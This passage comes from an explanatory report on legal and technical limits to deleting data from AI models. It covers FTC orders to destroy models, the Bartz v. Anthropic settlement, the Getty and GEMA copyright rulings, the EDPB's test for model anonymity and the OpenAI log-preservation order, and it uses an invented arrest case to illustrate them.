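If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can run the tests that detect hidden knowledge. But the developer cannot withdraw the version from before the removal from people who have already downloaded it, and anyone who downloads the new version can reverse weak unlearning with a little more training. Anyone with both versions can also compare them to look for what the developer removed.

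Downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, according to the research group Epoch AI, which uses its own measure of ability. So even if a company removes a dangerous skill from its hosted model, a downloadable model may acquire the same skill within months, and nobody could recall that model. The gap hardly matters for the woman, because even an old downloadable model can repeat the story of her arrest.

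## Legal orders to delete models and training data

Nobody can take back a model that other people have downloaded, but a regulator or court can order the company that trained it to destroy its own copies. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica to delete data about Facebook users, along with any "algorithms or equations" derived from it. Destroying a whole model avoids the main difficulty of unlearning, which is that the changed model might still hold the information. But someone still has to find every copy and confirm that the company destroyed it.

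### Four orders from the Federal Trade Commission

| Company | What it had to destroy | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Data from a Facebook app and anything derived from it, including algorithms | 10 days after the order took effect | Sworn statement |
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos and videos from closed accounts, face data without consent, and models trained on users' biometric data | 30 days for photos and videos, 90 days for the rest | Sworn statement for each category |
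| WW International (2022) | Children's data without parental consent, and models developed with children's data | 30 days for data, 90 days for models | Written statement about the accounts, sworn statement about the models |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Images from its facial recognition system, and any data or models derived from them | 45 days | Sworn statement |

Cambridge Analytica had declared bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the complaint, according to the FTC (2019), so there was hardly a company left to comply. The FTC's *Final Order* also required it to name, under oath, everyone it had shared the data with. The FTC could have used that list to trace copies, but the order did not require the company to ask those people to delete anything. Chief executive Alexander Nix and app developer Aleksandr Kogan signed separate settlements that also required them to destroy the data and the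 algorithms derived from it, as the FTC noted in its opinion on the case. Both men therefore had a duty to delete even if the company could not act.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, turned on face recognition automatically for most users and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Under the settlement, published as the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum could keep a user's face embedding, a list of numbers calculated from their face, if the user consented within 90 days. But it had to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, even if some of those users consented, so nobody had to work out whose photos had influenced which weights.

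Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* reports that Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order a "course correction" because it did not let the company keep what it had gained from the data. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, Everalbum also had to file a compliance report after a year, and the FTC promised to make the report public. The FTC could demand records on ten days' notice, interview employees who agreed to talk, and pose as a customer. However, Everalbum did not have to contact anyone who had already received one of its models.

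WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, owned Kurbo, a weight-loss app that collected information from children. Millar and Marshall describe a $1.5 million penalty and a 30-day deadline for deleting unlawfully collected data. The company could keep a child's data if a parent now consented. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) adds that WW had to explain how it had notified parents and for how many accounts. An investigator can check that number against the company's user records more easily than a bare statement that the data is gone. The order's definition of models, quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), is as broad as the one in the Everalbum order. The published accounts of the WW order's deletion terms mention no duty to contact other companies.

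Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in its stores. The FTC accused it of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers, and a federal judge entered a settlement in February 2024. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Rite Aid had 60 days to identify other companies that had received the images or anything derived from them. It had to send each company the complaint, tell it to delete the material and demand written confirmation. Rite Aid then had to forward its instructions and any replies to the FTC, which could see which companies had not answered.

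Suppose the pharmacy in the invented shoplifting case had used a similar system and sent the woman's photograph to a software vendor and the police. Under the terms of the Rite Aid order, the vendor would be told to delete the photograph and any model made with it. The police would not be told to delete anything, because the order excludes government bodies. Delaware's expungement law has the opposite gap, leaving out private buyers.

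Rite Aid could also comply fully even if the vendor ignored its request. The FTC announced that the order required outside assessments and an annual certification by the chief executive, but the assessments concerned the company's information security. None of the four orders required an independent inspector to look for surviving copies of the data or models.

The FTC has continued to use this remedy. In 2024 it ordered the antivirus company Avast to delete browsing data that Avast had passed to its subsidiary Jumpshot, along with any products or algorithms Jumpshot had derived from the data.

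### Pirated books in Bartz v. Anthropic

Writers who sued Anthropic won a settlement of 1.5 billion dollars, but it did not require the company to delete any models. They had accused Anthropic of downloading books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, which US copyright law permits, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The parties then settled, and the payment came to about 3,000 dollars for each of 482,460 books before fees.

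The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) gives Anthropic 30 days from the final judgment to destroy the files it downloaded from the two collections, along with every copy that came from them, and to certify the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers. The clause does not require a sworn certification, as the FTC's orders do, or let the lawyers inspect Anthropic's computers.

Anthropic may keep the books it scanned from paper. If it had both a pirated and a scanned copy of the same novel, it could lawfully keep the scanned copy, so an inspector who found the novel's text on its servers would need to know which copy it came from. A hash could identify an unchanged pirated file, but not a plain-text version made from it for training.

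The agreement doesn't require Anthropic to delete or change any trained models. In it, Anthropic states that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training data of any of its "commercially released" language models. If that is true, destroying the files doesn't require changing those models. But the statement doesn't cover models Anthropic used only internally, and the agreement provides no way to check it. The authors also gave up their claims over past training on the listed books, but kept any claims over what the models produce and over Anthropic's conduct after August 25, 2025.

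One class member asked the court to order the deletion of AI models. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, rejected the request in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) because it went beyond the settlement. She approved the agreement on July 20, which gave Anthropic until August 19 to destroy the files unless another legal duty required it to preserve them. The court can still enforce the terms, but the class's lawyers would first need some reason to think the certification was false.

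### Whether a model contains a copy

In November 2025, two courts reached different conclusions about whether a trained model contains copies of the works used to train it. The High Court in London considered the image generator Stable Diffusion, and a regional court in Munich considered two of OpenAI's language models.

The London claimant was Getty Images, which licenses photographs. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that Stability AI trained the model in the United Kingdom. Getty still argued that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by distributing the finished model there. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, explains that this argument depended on whether creating the model's weights in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright.

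According to Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that the law covers intangible things, so a model could in principle be an infringing copy. But she found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it had never contained or stored Getty's photographs. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that any use of copies during training made no difference.

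A week later, the Munich court ruled mostly in favour of GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA complained that ChatGPT could recite large parts of lyrics by nine well-known authors in response to simple requests. The court decided that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in the words of Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It treated memorizing the lyrics in the weights as one act of copying and showing them to a user as another.

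Part of the evidence was that the models gave the tokens in the lyrics very high probabilities, often close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. If a model gives each token in a passage a probability $p$ and picks tokens at random according to those probabilities, the chance of reproducing $n$ tokens exactly is

$$P(\text{exact passage}) = p^n$$

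If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it has about a 37% chance of producing a 100-token passage word for word. If the probability is 0.5, the chance is less than one in a trillion trillion. A model that only had a general sense of how German songs sound would therefore almost never produce a whole verse word for word.

OpenAI relied on a rule in EU law that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. In *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, Meese (2025) reports that the court applied the rule to preparing the training data but not to training the model. The court reasoned that lyrics left in the weights no longer serve any analysis. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects that the ruling stretches the meaning of "reproduction" and undermines the rule, because memorization is an incidental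 effect of training.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The London judge had found that the model before her held no copies, while the Munich court had seen a model reproduce the works. A single model could memorize a famous song and keep no recognizable trace of an obscure one, so whether it contains a copy may depend on the work.

Getty's appeal could make the contents of the weights irrelevant in Britain. Getty argues that something can be an infringing copy because of how it was made, even if it doesn't contain a copy. When Smith gave permission to appeal in December 2025, she said the issue had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The Munich ruling isn't final either, because OpenAI's appeal is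 before the city's Higher Regional Court.

The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. It also upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court acknowledged that training data is hard to remove from a model but still made the developer responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm suggests filters, licences or retraining future versions. A filter would stop ChatGPT from outputting the lyrics, but on the court's reasoning the copy would remain in the weights. Moving the model to servers outside Germany might satisfy the ban on storage without removing the lyrics from the model.

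GEMA can check part of the result itself by asking ChatGPT for the lyrics. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court also focused on outputs, suggesting that Google could be liable if Gemini's answers infringe copyright. The court does not have to follow that advice.

### Personal data inside a model

Copyright law would not help the woman in the invented case, because the newspaper presumably owns the rights to its report of her arrest. She would have to rely on privacy law and show that a model contains personal information about her.

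The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed this in its Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. The Board rejected the idea that a model is always anonymous because it stores numbers and not names. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it meets two conditions:

1. The chance that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
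2. The chance that someone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, on purpose or by accident, is also insignificant.

Regulators must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A filter on a chatbot may help meet the second condition, but it does little to meet the first if others can download the weights. The Board sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so regulators must judge each model separately.

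The developer has to supply evidence for its claim that the model is anonymous. This can include records of which data it left out, its training methods, and the results of attacks such as membership inference or attempts to make the model repeat its training data. If the documents don't support the claim, the regulator can conclude that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

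Under the opinion, regulators can fine a developer that trained a model on personal data unlawfully, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. If erasing only that part is not possible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. A regulator would probably find it disproportionate to destroy a large language model over one arrest report, though it might order a narrower measure.

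The opinion also covers a model that is trained unlawfully but later made truly anonymous. EU data protection law no longer applies to running such a model, although the developer can still face penalties for the training. A reliable test of unlearning is therefore valuable to a developer, since a good result could let it keep the model. A company that uses someone else's model must check to an appropriate degree whether the developer trained it lawfully.

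California adopted a similar definition by statute. AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's general privacy law to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output personal information. The right to delete can therefore in principle apply to a trained model, but the law doesn't explain what deletion from a model requires. A developer could argue that a filter is enough because the filtered system can no longer output the information, and the woman could reply that the model's weights can still produce it.

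She would probably lose before reaching that argument. California's law does not treat publicly available information as personal information, including facts from widely distributed media such as newspapers. The right to delete also doesn't yet cover information that a business obtained from someone else. AB 1008 would help her more if she had typed an account of the arrest into a chatbot and the developer had trained on it. Even then, she could not sue to enforce the deletion, because enforcement is up to California's privacy agency and attorney general.

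### When a court forbids deletion

In a lawsuit about training data, a court can order a company to keep information that its users want erased. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they argued that chats users had deleted might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

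Suppose the woman had pasted the old report into ChatGPT that June for help with a letter to a landlord, then deleted the chat. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. Under the order, the chat would have disappeared from her account, but OpenAI would have kept a copy for the lawsuit. In effect, deleted chats were sealed instead of erased, and most of the people affected had no part in the case.

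OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein let it stand in June. In October, Wang approved the parties' agreement to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

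The publishers had a serious reason to ask, because if a company deletes the records that might show infringement, a court can't tell later whether it happened. But removing names from a chat does not always hide who wrote it. If a chat includes a report of the woman's arrest, the date and the name of the pharmacy could still identify her.

Deletion orders usually make an exception for evidence, and the Everalbum order shows how to keep that exception from becoming permanent. The company had to list anything it retained and identify the law or court order that required it. Within 30 days of that requirement ending, it had to swear that it had deleted the material. The *Bartz* agreement also has an exception for evidence but does not mention a second certification. If another lawsuit required Anthropic to keep some of the pirated files, the authors' lawyers might not learn when it destroyed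 them.

### What the orders enforce in practice

In practice, the FTC's orders and the *Bartz* settlement mostly enforce the destruction of files that the company knows it has. The usual proof is a statement from the company. A sworn statement gives some assurance, because an executive who knowingly lies in one risks prosecution for perjury, and a former employee or a later lawsuit could expose the lie. But an executive might sign in good faith without knowing that an engineer had kept an old checkpoint, or that another team had fine-tuned the banned model and renamed it.

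The words "in whole or in part" are broad enough to cover that fine-tuned model, and arguably a student distilled from the original. To comply, a company needs records of the data and earlier models used to make each of its models. Everalbum had to keep all the records needed to demonstrate compliance, so the FTC could have asked to see them. Such records can help find forgotten copies, but a dishonest developer could falsify them, just as it could forge a training log.

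Neither the FTC's four orders nor the *Bartz* agreement requires testing any model the company keeps. That is reasonable when the company has to destroy every affected model, since none is left to test. The lack of a test is a greater weakness in *Bartz*, where the authors have to accept Anthropic's account of what its commercial models were trained on. The European Board's opinion comes closest to requiring a test, because a regulator can examine the attacks a developer has run on its own model. However, withstanding those attacks is only partial evidence that the model is anonymous.

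Regulators have mainly ordered companies to delete models that did a narrow job, such as recognizing faces. Replacing such a model may be expensive, but the company knows roughly which data it needs. A general-purpose language model is trained on billions of documents, most of which have nothing to do with any one complaint. Destroying it to remove a small part of what it learned would deprive its users of a service. The larger the model, the more likely a court is to accept money, a filter or the destruction of the source files rather than order the model deleted.

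The FTC could make deletion orders stricter, without new mathematics, by requiring outside assessors to check the deletions. It already requires such assessors for information security, as it did with Rite Aid. An assessor could search the company's storage for files whose hashes match those of banned files, trace which models came from the deleted one, and interview the engineers who trained them. The assessor could still miss a copy on an undisclosed machine, but would have a fair chance of finding a forgotten checkpoint.
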